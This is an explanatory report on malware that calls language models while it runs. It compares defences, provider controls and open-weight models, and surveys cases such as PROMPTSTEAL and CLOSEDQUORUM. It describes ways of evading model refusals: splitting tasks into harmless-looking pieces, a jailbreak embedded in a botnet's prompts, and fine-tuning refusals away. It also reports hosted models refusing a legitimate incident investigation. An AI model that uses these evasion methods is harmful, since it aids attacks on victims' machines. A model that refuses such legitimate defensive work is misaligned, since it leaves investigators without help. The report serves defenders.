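# Safeguards against malware that uses AI models while it runs

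## Malware, language models and where protection normally sits

Malware is software that someone places on a computer covertly in order to do harm. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, count as harm anything that destroys data or compromises the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a victim's data, applications or operating system. A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text, including computer code and commands. Some attackers now combine the two. Their malware sends requests to a language model while it runs on the victim's machine, and acts on whatever comes back. (An attacker who only asks a chatbot for help with writing malware beforehand presents a different problem, because the finished program never contacts a model.)

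Security companies look for malicious files and suspicious activity on computers and networks. AI companies decide who may use the models they run, and train those models to refuse some requests. Both kinds of defense apply to malware that calls a model, but at different steps of the attack, so judging a safeguard requires knowing which step it affects.

A harmless program can show most of the steps. Its user wants a list of the files in a folder that are written in the programming language Python. The program asks a language model for a suitable command, receives `ls *.py`, and runs it. On a Mac or Linux machine, this command lists every file in the folder whose name ends in .py. Intruders also list files, and the command looks the same when they do. According to MITRE's *File and Directory Discovery*, an entry in the US non-profit's public catalogue of attack techniques, what intruders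 find can shape what they do next, including whether they fully infect the machine.

### What malware does after it lands

An infection often starts with a small program, which analysts call a first-stage loader. The program that does the real damage, called the payload, arrives later. Souppaya and Scarfone give the example of an attack in which spam lures people to a website that exploits a flaw in their operating system to install a Trojan horse, a program that looks benign but hides a malicious purpose. The Trojan horse then installs keystroke loggers, which record what the victim types, and rootkits, which hide the intrusion. Sending the payload separately lets the attacker inspect the machine that the loader has reached before sending anything valuable to it. According to MITRE's *Command and Control*, communicating in several stages also makes an attack's traffic harder to spot.

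Many payloads then wait for orders from a command server, which the security company CrowdStrike describes in its *Command and control definition* as a machine that sends commands to compromised computers and receives data from them. For example, an attacker who wants to know what a victim's machine holds can use the server to send an instruction to list files. The malware runs the instruction and sends back the file names, and the attacker chooses which files to copy. Data theft of this kind can be slow. Souppaya and Scarfone describe intruders who keep up their surveillance for weeks, months or even years.

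The connection to the server is a weak point because a defender who learns the server's address can block it at the firewall, which controls what network traffic may pass. Attackers respond by disguising the traffic. Some relay their orders through a popular web service. According to MITRE, this works as cover because machines on the victim's network were probably contacting the service before the break-in, and the service usually encrypts its traffic. Companies that sell access to language models also run popular web services.

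### How defenders catch it

The oldest method compares files with known malware. The simplest version compares hashes, which are short values computed from a file's contents. A hash reliably identifies an exact copy, but changing a single byte of the file prevents a match. Content rules can still detect an altered file because they search for characteristic fragments inside it. MITRE's *File Analysis* lists both techniques.

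Analysts commonly write content rules for YARA, a pattern-matching program whose rewritten version, YARA-X, reached its first stable release in June 2025. A YARA rule lists pieces of text or sequences of bytes and states a condition that a file must meet to match. An example in *YARA and YARA-X*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, looks for four fragments typical of scripts that download and run further code. The fragments score 30, 30, 25 and 15 points, and the rule matches at 70, so a file must contain at least three of them. The notes also advise against text patterns shorter than six to eight characters, because short ones such as `ls` appear in too many harmless files.

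These file patterns, or signatures, work well on malware that has already been caught and studied, but much less well on new malware. As early as 2013, Souppaya and Scarfone wrote that antivirus software could not keep up with attackers who sent a different version to each victim, and they recommended combining several detection methods.

One alternative is to run the suspect file and see what happens. Analysts do this in a sandbox, an artificial environment, often a simulated computer, where the program can't reach anything of value. They can then learn what the program does without taking its code apart. MITRE's *Dynamic Analysis* describes ways this fails. Malware can detect that it is in a simulation, for instance because the machine's listed manufacturer sells virtualization software, and then avoid doing anything harmful. It may also do nothing until a certain date or until it receives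 a particular command from outside, and a short test will miss this.

In behavioral detection, security software on the real machine records which files running programs open, which system functions they use, and which program started which. MITRE's *Process Analysis* lists a dozen varieties, including analysis of scripts as they execute and of a process's "ancestry", the chain of programs that led to it. The file-listing example shows why this is difficult. *File and Directory Discovery*, from the security company Elastic, describes a rule that raised an alert when the same user ran three directory-listing commands on the same Windows machine within a minute. Elastic rated the alert low in severity and told analysts they could dismiss it if nothing else about the user or machine looked wrong. It retired the rule in August 2022.

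Listing files is too common to be evidence of malware by itself, so defenders have to consider the context. MITRE's *Recursive Enumeration of Files and Directories Across Privilege Contexts* (2025) recommends checking which process issued the commands, under which user account, and how quickly, and gives more than 50 directory queries in 30 seconds as an example of a burst. A programmer typing `ls *.py` into a terminal should not trigger an alert, but the same command is worth checking if it comes from a program that arrived as an email attachment an hour ago and has since opened several hundred documents.

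### How a program gets a command from a model

The AI company Anthropic publishes almost exactly this example in the instructions for developers who use its Claude models. The following description of a request combines details from its *Bash tool* page and two companion pages.

1. The program composes a prompt, the text that tells the model what the program wants. Here it asks for a list of all Python files in the current directory. The program also declares that it is able to run shell commands, the typed instructions that an operating system obeys.
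2. The program attaches an API key and sends the request over the internet to the provider, the company that runs the model. The key is a secret string that tells the provider which account is asking. Anthropic's *API overview* explains that each account has a monthly spending cap and a maximum number of requests per minute, and that the reply carries an identifier for the request and another for the organization behind the key.
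3. The provider's servers run the model on the prompt, and the model generates text. In this case the text contains the command `ls *.py`, marked off so that the program can find it. The model may also decline, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists "refusal" among the reasons for which a response can end.
4. The program extracts the command and runs it on its own machine.
5. If the task needs more steps, the program sends the result back (two file names, in Anthropic's example) together with the earlier messages, since the provider's interface does not remember them. The model then generates either another command or a closing answer.

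In the fourth step, a separate program decides what to do with the text the model produces. Anthropic writes of commands and other actions of this sort, "The model never runs anything on its own." Any check on the command before it runs therefore has to come from whoever wrote that program.

Careful developers add checks. The programmer Simon Willison released a small tool that turns a plain request into a terminal command but doesn't run it until the user has read it and pressed Enter. Willison (2024) still called the tool "a very dangerous piece of software" in *llm cmd undo last git commit* and warned people who aren't fluent in using a terminal not to use it. Anthropic suggests that developers accept only commands from an approved list and log everything that runs, though it describes its own sample check as "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary". For real protection,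 it tells them to run the whole session in an isolated container or virtual machine.

An attacker who writes the program will include none of these protections, so there is no user to approve the command and no approved list. The only remaining protections are whatever the provider and the model do in the second and third steps, and the security software on the victim's machine when the command runs.

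The arrangement also changes what the usual detection methods can examine. A conventional program that lists Python files contains the command in its code. The model-calling version contains a prompt, a provider's address and usually a key, and the command does not exist until the model generates it. For this reason, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne say in their presentation *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* that traditional signatures fail against code generated at run time. They also found that much of this malware stores its keys and prompts in readable form in the file, so YARA rules can search for those. In a sandbox with no internet connection, the malware could not get the command from a provider, so there would be little to observe. Behavioral monitoring is affected least, because `ls *.py` does the same thing on the machine whether a person or a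 model wrote it.

The model provider does some of what the attacker's command server would otherwise do. The malware's traffic goes to a reputable address that many offices contact all day, but the provider owns that address and can cut off the attacker's account.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The discussion so far assumes a hosted model, which stays on a provider's servers and answers requests over the internet. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if users can run all of it independently. This excludes models that stay partly with the developer or work only on approved hardware.

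A model can be both hosted and open-weight. The company hosting it can check keys and enforce limits as it would for any other model, but a customer who dislikes those limits can download the same model and run it elsewhere.

The file-listing program would need little change to use a local model. The software that Willison's tool extends can send prompts either to remote providers or to models installed on the user's own computer, according to ManKier's *llm*, an online copy of its manual. With a local model, the program still composes a prompt, receives `ls *.py` and runs it, but no provider checks a key, no account has a spending cap, and no request crosses the internet. An attacker could also install an open-weight model on a rented server and have the malware call it there. The server would then work much like a traditional command server.

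This changes the evidence that a program leaves behind. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that Talos, Cisco's security research group, built to find malware that involves AI. One filter searches for the internet addresses of providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and another searches for the names of programs and file formats that people use to run models on their own machines.

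Running a model without an outside provider can help defenders too. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the company's staff tried to analyze the attack with hosted models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted, self-run model as a backup. This is a single incident, but it shows why it is hard to judge a request by its text, since an investigator and an attacker may send much the same thing.

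### Safeguards in the model and its output

Refusal means that a model declines to answer a request it classes as harmful. It happens between the prompt and the generated text, before any command exists. Both hosted and open-weight models can refuse, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people who hold the weights can remove refusal much more easily, for example by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose.

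Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights. It acts before the chain begins, when somebody tries to strip a downloaded model of its refusals. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers who work on tamper resistance want removing the refusals to require an amount of work closer to a full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

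A watermark is a statistical pattern placed in a model's output so that its origin can be tested later. It is added as the model generates the text, but it is useful only once an investigator recovers that text. By then, the malware may already have run the command the model generated.

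## How run-time use differs from help with writing malware

Refusal and account controls also apply when a person asks a chatbot for help writing malware. But once that person has working code, the attack no longer needs the model, and closing the account doesn't stop copies already running on victims' machines. Malware that calls a model during the attack still needs the model's answers, so refusing the request or closing the account may still disrupt the attack.

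### Two conditions

In run-time use, a malicious program gets output from a model during an attack, and that output changes what the program does. The file-listing program described earlier would meet both conditions if an attacker used it, because it receives `ls *.py` from the model and runs that command. Development-time misuse, in which a person uses a model to write or improve malware before deploying it, doesn't meet the first condition, even if the model wrote all of the code.

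Security companies draw this distinction differently. *AI Malware*, by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, covers malicious software whose development or run-time behavior depends on generative AI. That definition suits the company's aim of tracking how far attackers have adopted AI, but it is too broad for judging a safeguard, because it groups ransomware that a model helped to write with a program that requests new commands from a model on every machine. *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, is more useful for judging safeguards because it separates AI that writes malware from AI that makes decisions for it, either remotely or on the victim's machine.

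### Where the model runs and what it does

The model's location determines who could cut the malware off from it.

| Where the model runs | Whose account the request uses | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's servers | The attacker's | The provider |
| A rented host running open weights | The attacker's | The company that owns the host |
| Software already on the victim's machine | Usually the victim's | The victim, or a provider behind the software |
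| A model shipped with the malware | None | Only the victim |

PROMPTSTEAL, also known as LameHug, is malware that the state-sponsored hacking group APT28 used against Ukraine in 2025. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that the malware gets its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face's service. Google's researchers said it was the first time they had seen malware query a language model in live operations, according to Decipher's *Google: Threat Actors Testing AI During Malware Execution* (2025). Hugging Face could close the account, but APT28 could then run the same model on a rented server.

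Malware is harder for a provider to block when it uses the victim's own software. Recorded Future notes that some malware uses model services already available on the machine, which send its remote requests. Unit 42 warned in September 2026 that attackers can hijack an organization's AI services after breaking in. Their requests then blend in with expected traffic, and the victim pays for them. The provider sees a legitimate customer's account and can't close it without cutting off the customer.

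Malware that includes its own AI model remains hypothetical outside research. Recorded Future found no confirmed example in public reports, and as of March 2026 Unit 42 knew of no attack in the wild that ran its decision-making model on the victim's machine.

Programs also differ in the job they give the model. PROMPTSTEAL's model writes commands. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program in Recorded Future's list, uses Google's Gemini to rewrite its own source code. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which uses models to choose its next action so that no person has to send it orders. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports that no deployment of CLOSEDQUORUM has been confirmed.

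Some malware uses a model to assess the victim. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, which steals passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, then has models profile its victims and rank their most valuable assets. Unit 42 examined a dropper, a program that installs other malware, which uses GPT-4 to decide whether a machine is safe to infect. It sends the model a list of running programs, network details, connected USB devices and the time since the last restart. GPT-4 returns a yes or no with a reason, and the dropper launches its payload only on a yes. In one log from August 2025, GPT-4 answered no because the machine was running Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool, and the dropper recorded that it would try again.

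Which safeguards can work depends on the job the malware gives the model. The dropper's prompt stated its purpose openly, and GPT-4 answered anyway. A more careful malware author could remove that text and send only the machine data, which an IT administrator might also send to a model, so the model would be unlikely to refuse. A yes-or-no answer is also far too short to carry a useful watermark.

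### Cases near the boundary

The ransomware group FunkSec, which encrypts victims' files and demands payment to restore them, claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) concluded that the group had probably developed its tools with AI assistance, partly because the code contained long comments in perfect English while members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The ransomware itself follows fixed instructions to switch off Windows' built-in antivirus, stop the programs on a hard-coded list and encrypt files drive by drive. Check Point's analysis describes no calls to a model, so this is development-time misuse. Closing the developer's AI account would not have stopped the ransomware from encrypting files on machines it had already reached.

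Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) says of the AI component in such malware, "It changes how the code is authored, not how it executes." This is true of FunkSec, which accounts for most of the samples Unit 42 found on customers' machines, but not of the dropper, whose next step depends on GPT-4's answer.

MalTerminal could count as either help with development or run-time use, depending on where it runs. Its operator chooses between ransomware and code that gives an attacker remote control of a machine, and GPT-4 then writes the chosen payload. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had deployed it. An attacker who generates the payload on their own machine and then sends it out has used the model for development. If MalTerminal ran on the victim's machine and executed the code GPT-4 returned, it would meet both conditions for run-time use.

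Malware can also contact an AI provider without using a model. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor, a program that gives intruders continued access to a machine, which received commands through OpenAI's servers. The attacker left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, using a service meant for building custom AI assistants. The malware fetched each command, ran it and posted the result for the attacker to collect. OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited requests and had not used any models, so there was no point at which a model could have refused. OpenAI could still act against the account, and it disabled both the account and its API key after Microsoft shared its findings.

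The security company Akamai found malware that sends its traffic to the attacker's own server on Tencent Cloud, at an address that resembles the ones chat models use. The requests lack the model name, conversation and authorization key that a chat model service would normally require, and the malware expects replies in a different format. Akamai allows that a model could in theory sit behind the server, but judges the address to be camouflage. Without evidence of model output, this is an ordinary command server. Tencent could shut it down, but no AI company has an account to close. Network monitoring could also mistake the traffic for normal use of AI.

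A downloaded model can carry malware too. Some model file formats allow code to run when someone loads the file, and an attacker can hide malicious code there. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models from public platforms and detected 41 malicious ones. Users had downloaded one 108 times before the scan caught it. The hidden code is conventional malware that doesn't need the model to generate any text, so training the model to refuse wouldn't stop it. Scanning the files helps, as do formats such as SafeTensors, which prevent code execution by design.

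#### Model output that makes no difference

Unit 42 also studied an infostealer, malware that collects data such as browser cookies and sends it to the attacker. It makes four calls to GPT-3.5-Turbo:

- Two calls return the names of techniques for avoiding detection or disguising data. The program records the names but never carries out the techniques.
- Another returns a number between 1,000 and 5,000, and the program pauses for that many milliseconds.
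- The remaining call returns a reassuring sentence, which the program attaches to the request that carries the stolen data.

Unit 42 calls this "AI theater". The pause and the sentence do change what the program does, so the second condition has to require a change that matters to the attack. A practical test is to replace the model's answer with a fixed one. The infostealer already does this for the pause, which lasts two seconds if the call fails, and the theft can still go ahead. Blocking its access to OpenAI would therefore protect nobody. With a fixed answer, the dropper would launch its payload on every machine or on none, so the model's output matters to that attack.

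Surveys that search files for signs of model calls can miss this difference. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found patterns of run-time model integration in roughly 8% of its samples. Such a pattern shows that a program may be able to call a model, but the infostealer can do that too and gains nothing from it.

#### Models on the attacker's side

A botnet is a group of infected machines that an attacker controls together. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2* describes one whose controller uses GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face's staff used to investigate the break-in at their company. The controller reaches the model through a service run by the chip company NVIDIA and sends it information about the botnet and the controller's own machine. The controller then turns parts of the model's answers into proposed actions and queues them until the operator runs them all with one command.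 A few minor actions, such as adding to a log, can run without approval.

ToxNetV2 meets both conditions, although a person usually approves the model's proposals before they are carried out. The ordinary infected machines do not use the model, so security software on them has no model requests to find. Adding another victim doesn't necessarily add another request. The model can still refuse requests from the controller, and the provider's controls still apply to them. ToxNetV2's author evidently expected refusals, because the built-in prompts include a jailbreak, text intended to stop the model from declining.

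An attacker can also use a model to direct an attack without putting a program that calls the model on the victim's machine. In a separate investigation, Unit 42 recovered the records of an AI agent, a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out the actions it chooses. A Chinese-speaking attacker ran the agent with a DeepSeek model. During a session in May 2026, the agent found 84 installations of one product and failed to break into the one it identified as vulnerable. It then tried another product and failed to break into that too.

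The model's output clearly changed what this agent did. But the agent was a general-purpose tool on the attacker's own system, so this doesn't count as run-time use by malware in the sense used here. The case is still evidence about providers' safeguards. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed to be linked to the campaign.

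### Does needing a model make malware easier to stop?

The case for safeguards against run-time use depends heavily on how often the attacker needs a model. A developer who uses a model to write malware needs to succeed only once. If a model refuses, the developer can reword the request or try another model, then copy the working code as often as necessary. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes criminals who split a malicious task into harmless-looking pieces, spread these across several sessions or models, and assemble the code offline.

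Malware developers do return to AI models for help with new builds. Unit 42 counted seven builds of FunkSec's ransomware in six days, a pace it attributes to AI assistance. A refusal could have slowed the next build but could not have disabled the seven that already existed.

#### Needing an answer on every victim's machine

Run-time malware has to query the model from each machine it infects only if the attacker can't get the answers in advance. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, uses a model to generate commands that collect system information and copy documents from specific folders. If the same commands work on every victim's machine, the developer could generate them once and put them in the program, so the misuse would happen during development instead of at run time.

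Storing the answers also lets the developer test them first. *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* reports that Netskope researchers got GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to generate malicious code, but that the code was too unreliable for malware to depend on. Current models write much better code, but a developer can still repair a faulty script before release, while a program already running on a victim's machine would have to detect the fault and recover from it.

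An attacker might still want a model to write new code on each machine, because code that varies is harder to match with a signature. The attacker could also get this variation by having a model produce hundreds of variants before the attack and sending a different one to each victim. A model is most needed while the malware runs when the answer depends on something the attacker learns only after breaking in. For example, the dropper asks the model about the programs running on the victim's machine. But Unit 42 points out that malware has traditionally made the same decision with fixed lists and rules. Without the model, such malware might make the decision less accurately but still work.

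#### More requests, more chances to intervene

If malware needs a new answer from the model on each of 1,000 machines, the provider receives at least 1,000 requests. If the provider recognizes the attack after the first 50 machines and disables the API key, the malware on the other 950 can't use that key to get an answer. The model's refusals are less dependable, because a prompt that has worked once may well work again, so repeated requests don't give the model independent chances to stop the attack.

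An attacker can prepare for losing an account by using several providers. CLOSEDQUORUM queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, and can continue if one of them becomes unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), so quick action by a single provider may achieve little. The attacker whose agent Unit 42 investigated had also set up several models, and Unit 42 thinks the providers' controls probably led the attacker to choose the most permissive one.

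Each backup provider may require another account and key, and gives another company a chance to notice the attack. If all the built-in keys stop working, the attacker has to get new ones to the infected machines through some other channel, such as a command server, which defenders can try to find and block.

#### The evidence that requests leave behind

The malware has keys and prompts embedded in it, and its requests can leave records of the account's activity with the provider. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro discovered MalTerminal by searching files for such prompts and using a language model to judge whether they were malicious. If all copies of a program use the same account, finding a key in one copy and having the provider disable it can help stop the others.

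Malware that uses a local model leaves no records with a model provider. SentinelOne expects more capable criminal groups to use local and self-hosted models by default once those models work well enough. PromptLock, an early ransomware prototype, already used an open-weight model through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware.

That is a forecast. In March 2026, Unit 42 reported that real attackers still had significant difficulty deploying local models on victims' systems or building them into malware. The argument from dependence therefore fits most of the run-time malware found so far, but it relies on current methods, which attackers can change. For example, they could run a model on a rented server instead of installing one on every victim's machine, although defenders who found the server could block it like any command server.

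## Which programs have been found and how common they are

Security researchers have publicly described about a dozen programs, including some prototypes, that get output from a language model during an attack. The best evidence of real attacks is for PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28 used against Ukraine, and QUIETVAULT, which steals software developers' passwords and keys. Most of the others are experiments or have no confirmed victims. It is much harder to estimate how common such malware is on ordinary computers, because the main attempt to count it, by Unit 42, mostly counted other kinds of malware.

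### PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine

CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, identified PROMPTSTEAL in July 2025 and named it LameHug. The malware arrived as an email attachment. According to *From Prompt to Payload*, an analysis by the security company Splunk, some copies posed as AI image generators. One of these did generate pictures on request while it queried a language model in the background. Another version opened a decoy PDF aimed at a government agency.

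PROMPTSTEAL uses the Qwen language model only to generate Windows commands that collect system details and documents. The malware sends the model fixed prompts, runs the returned commands without checking them, and uploads the results to the attacker's server. Splunk intercepted the model's answers and found standard Windows utilities such as `systeminfo` and `xcopy`, which administrators also use.

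Evidence that PROMPTSTEAL reached real targets comes from two organizations with different sources of information: CERT-UA, which responds to incidents in Ukraine, and Google, which tracks state-sponsored hackers worldwide. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a November report from the company's Threat Intelligence Group, lists the malware as "observed in operations" and attributes it to APT28. Recorded Future describes confidence in that attribution as moderate. Neither Google nor Splunk reports how many machines PROMPTSTEAL infected or which documents the attackers obtained.

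Google also thinks the malware probably used stolen Hugging Face keys. If so, disabling those keys would cut off their owners as well as the attacker.

### Three programs that use only Gemini

Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here*, they were searching VirusTotal, a public service that checks uploaded files for malware, for code that contacted Gemini. PROMPTFLUX prompts Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognize it. One variant requests a complete rewrite every hour. The program is meant to save each new version in the folder of programs that Windows starts automatically, and it tries to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders.

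PROMPTFLUX was unfinished when Google examined it. In one version, the developer had switched off the function that replaces the program's code, but the program still logged Gemini's answers. The program also limited how often it could contact Gemini. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device or network, and disabled the accounts and other assets connected with it.

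Google found HONESTCUE in September 2025 and described it in the February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. HONESTCUE prompts Gemini for a short program that downloads and starts another piece of malware. It compiles this program in memory, so a scanner that examines files on the disk misses the code. The prompts specify exactly what the code has to do, and the developer could have stored a working answer in advance, so Gemini helps hide HONESTCUE but makes no decisions for it. A single VirusTotal user uploaded the samples, with small changes from one to the next, and Google thinks one person or a small group was still testing the idea.

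Using a model makes more sense in PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET discovered in February 2026. It attacks Android phones and tries to lock itself in the list of recently used apps, so that neither the user nor the system can easily close it. The steps for locking an app differ between manufacturers, so a fixed script would fail on many phones. PROMPTSPY instead sends Gemini a description of everything on the screen, and Gemini returns the position to tap. The malware taps there, sends back a description of the new screen, and repeats this until Gemini confirms that the app is locked.

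ESET describes the use of Gemini as a relatively minor part of PROMPTSPY. The malware's main purpose is to let the attacker watch and operate the phone remotely, and the component that does this doesn't use Gemini. Google suspects that the developers had wider plans. The May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that the program supplies the goal separately from the main prompt, so the same code could use Gemini for other tasks. ESET had described the prompt as fixed, but the two accounts agree on what PROMPTSPY was doing with Gemini.

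ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any customer's device and thought the malware might be a proof of concept. But somebody uploaded four samples to VirusTotal from Argentina, and ESET traced them to a distribution website and a fake bank page, both already offline. A related malicious app showed the same bank page in Spanish. A demonstration would have little need for a fake bank page, so a real campaign is plausible, though nobody has confirmed a victim. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official app store and disabled the assets connected with it.

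### CLOSEDQUORUM's vote

Talos used its CAIRN toolkit to find CLOSEDQUORUM and published an analysis in September 2026. The program runs on Windows and tries to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. To choose its next action, it queries models from up to four companies in turn. Each model selects one action from a limited set, and the program carries out the one selected most often. Fetterman believes it is the first publicly documented Windows implant to use models to make these decisions.

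Fetterman worked this out from the program's code. The public version contained placeholder API keys and a dummy address for reporting back, so it couldn't have received an answer from any of the four providers. Talos never observed a complete run, so it has no evidence of whether the models would respond to these requests, whether their answers would match, or whether a vote would lead to better choices than using a single model.

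Talos found development builds showing that whoever builds a copy of the program inserts the real keys at that stage. This would suit a product whose buyers supply their own keys, but also a project that its developer never finished. Fetterman linked the developer to posts about payment-card fraud on criminal forums, dating back to 2025, which makes it less likely that the program is an innocent demonstration. The posts don't show that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack, and Talos has not confirmed any deployment.

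### The cases compared

The remaining programs range from active malware to university research. Google has seen QUIETVAULT in real operations, where it used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for passwords and keys. VOLTA sends its requests to Anthropic's Claude by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude*. PromptLock is a prototype by researchers at New York University. Recorded Future judges that MalTerminal was almost certainly a harmless experiment too, because it includes a feature that writes a malware analysis report on the code it has just generated.

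| Program | Where the model ran | The model's job | Evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL (LameHug) | Hugging Face's servers | Write commands that collect data | Strong: CERT-UA and Google |
| QUIETVAULT | Reached through AI tools on the victim's machine | Search for passwords and keys | Strong: Google saw it in operations |
| PROMPTSPY | Google's servers | Choose where to tap on a phone | Suggestive: distribution site, no confirmed victim |
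| VOLTA | A provider's servers, Claude by default | Rank the victim's valuables | Unclear |
| Unit 42's GPT-4 dropper | OpenAI's servers | Decide whether to infect a machine | Unclear: a log shows that it ran |
| Unit 42's GPT-3.5 infostealer | OpenAI's servers | Nothing the theft depends on | Unclear |
| ToxNetV2 | NVIDIA's service | Propose actions to a botnet's operator | Unclear |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Up to four providers' servers | Vote on the next action | Weak: criminal links, no confirmed deployment |
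| HONESTCUE | Google's servers | Write code that fetches other malware | Weak: apparently still in testing |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google's servers | Rewrite the malware's own code | None: could not yet compromise a victim |
| MalTerminal | OpenAI's servers | Write ransomware or remote-control code | None |
| PromptLock | An open-weight model, through Ollama | Write scripts that steal and encrypt files | None: university prototype |

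The two programs with the strongest evidence use AI models for simple tasks. PROMPTSTEAL uses one to write a few commands that any Windows administrator could write, and QUIETVAULT uses one to help search files. The more ambitious designs, in which a model rewrites the malware or directs the whole attack, have no confirmed victims.

### Recorded Future's maturity levels

Recorded Future proposes a five-level scale for judging how advanced attackers' use of AI is. It applies the scale to cases up to November 2025.

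1. Experimenting: people build prototypes and demonstrations. PROMPTFLUX, PromptLock and MalTerminal are here.
2. Adopting: attackers use AI for familiar work, such as writing phishing emails and code.
3. Optimizing: attackers make a model part of the attack itself, for instance by having it generate commands. PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT are here.
4. Transforming: AI agents plan and carry out attacks in several steps, with a person involved. The only malicious case is an espionage campaign in which Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code.
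5. Scaling: agents run entire campaigns without human oversight. Recorded Future found no verified case.

Critics disputed how autonomous the espionage campaign was, because people still made some decisions. Everything else Recorded Future examined belongs in the first three levels.

The scale is useful for checking headlines, but it combines how much of the attack the model controls with whether criminals or spies have used the program. PROMPTFLUX is at Level 1 because it is an experiment, although having a model rewrite running malware is technically more ambitious than having it write phishing emails, which is Level 2. CLOSEDQUORUM, which appeared after these cases, would be even harder to place, because its design removes the human operator, as at Level 5, but the evidence for its use is no better than for a Level 1 prototype. A safeguard's designer would want to know the two separately,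 because the malware's design determines where the safeguard could act and the evidence of use determines how urgent it is.

### Has any malware brought its own model?

Recorded Future found no confirmed malware that ships with its own language model, and this appears to have remained true through 2026. HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY use Gemini, CLOSEDQUORUM uses outside providers, and VOLTA uses Claude by default. QUIETVAULT uses tools it finds on the machine and brings no model with it. PromptLock can use a local model, but it is a research prototype.

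A few discoveries come close to being counterexamples. One that ESET mentions is Android.Phantom, malware that the security company Dr.Web found committing advertising fraud. It uses machine-learning models to recognize advertisements in screenshots and then clicks on them. These models analyze images and don't generate commands or code, so Android.Phantom isn't a counterexample, but it shows that attackers will use a specialized model when it suits the job.

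A more unusual case appeared in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of about 3.27 million public model repositories that found five malicious models. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of model files in GGUF, a common format for running models locally. The attacker later altered the template that formats each prompt so that the model would print a command for unpacking the trojan.

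The language model delivered with this malware helps the attack by repeating a command that the attacker chose in advance. Replacing the model with a text file containing that command would change only the disguise, so the case fails the fixed-answer test for run-time use. The figure in Düzgün's title, 2,428, counts downloads of the five models, and a download isn't necessarily an infection.

Attackers have also run AI on computing power that a victim pays for. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who used an exposed access token to get into an organization's cloud account, then switched on its AI services, set up computers there and requested more graphics hardware. This is closer to theft of computing power than to malware that carries a model from one victim to the next.

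The absence of confirmed cases is less reassuring because local models are harder to notice than hosted ones. Google found PROMPTFLUX by looking for calls to Gemini, and a program with its own model makes no such calls. Researchers are looking for both kinds, since Talos' toolkit also searches for traces of local models, but a provider can't discover a local model by reviewing its own accounts.

### Unit 42's 405 samples

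In an August 2026 study, Unit 42 tried to measure how much AI-enabled malware reaches real organizations. It assembled 405 samples and searched for them in records from its parent company's customers. Only 12, about 3%, had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's products had raised alerts on all 12. A separate search of files that firewalls and other products had forwarded for analysis found roughly 15 to 20. Unit 42 concluded that existing defenses already catch these threats.

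Very little of the study concerns malware that calls a model, so it is not good evidence that such malware is rare and easy to stop.

#### What counted as AI-enabled

Unit 42 deliberately included any sample in which AI was a working part of the malware, part of how it was delivered, or only part of its branding. A program that secretly mined cryptocurrency could qualify because its filename contained "ChatGPT". The study doesn't give the number of samples that call a model while they run, so the share of those samples that reached a customer can't be calculated.

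The 12 samples from customers' computers belong to five families, and Unit 42 describes none of them as calling a model at run time:

- FunkSec is the ransomware whose developer probably had AI assistance.
- Recipe Lister is a fake recipe app that installs a backdoor.
- Oyster is a backdoor that arrived in a fake Dropbox installer.
- Rhadamanthys is an infostealer that arrived through an attack involving AI.
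- The last is a malicious Windows component that imitates part of a Chinese security product. Unit 42 included it because it arrived alongside lures that used AI brands.

Eight of the 12 samples in the group are FunkSec variants. The study's text mentions seven, but its list of samples has eight, and the total of 12 requires eight.

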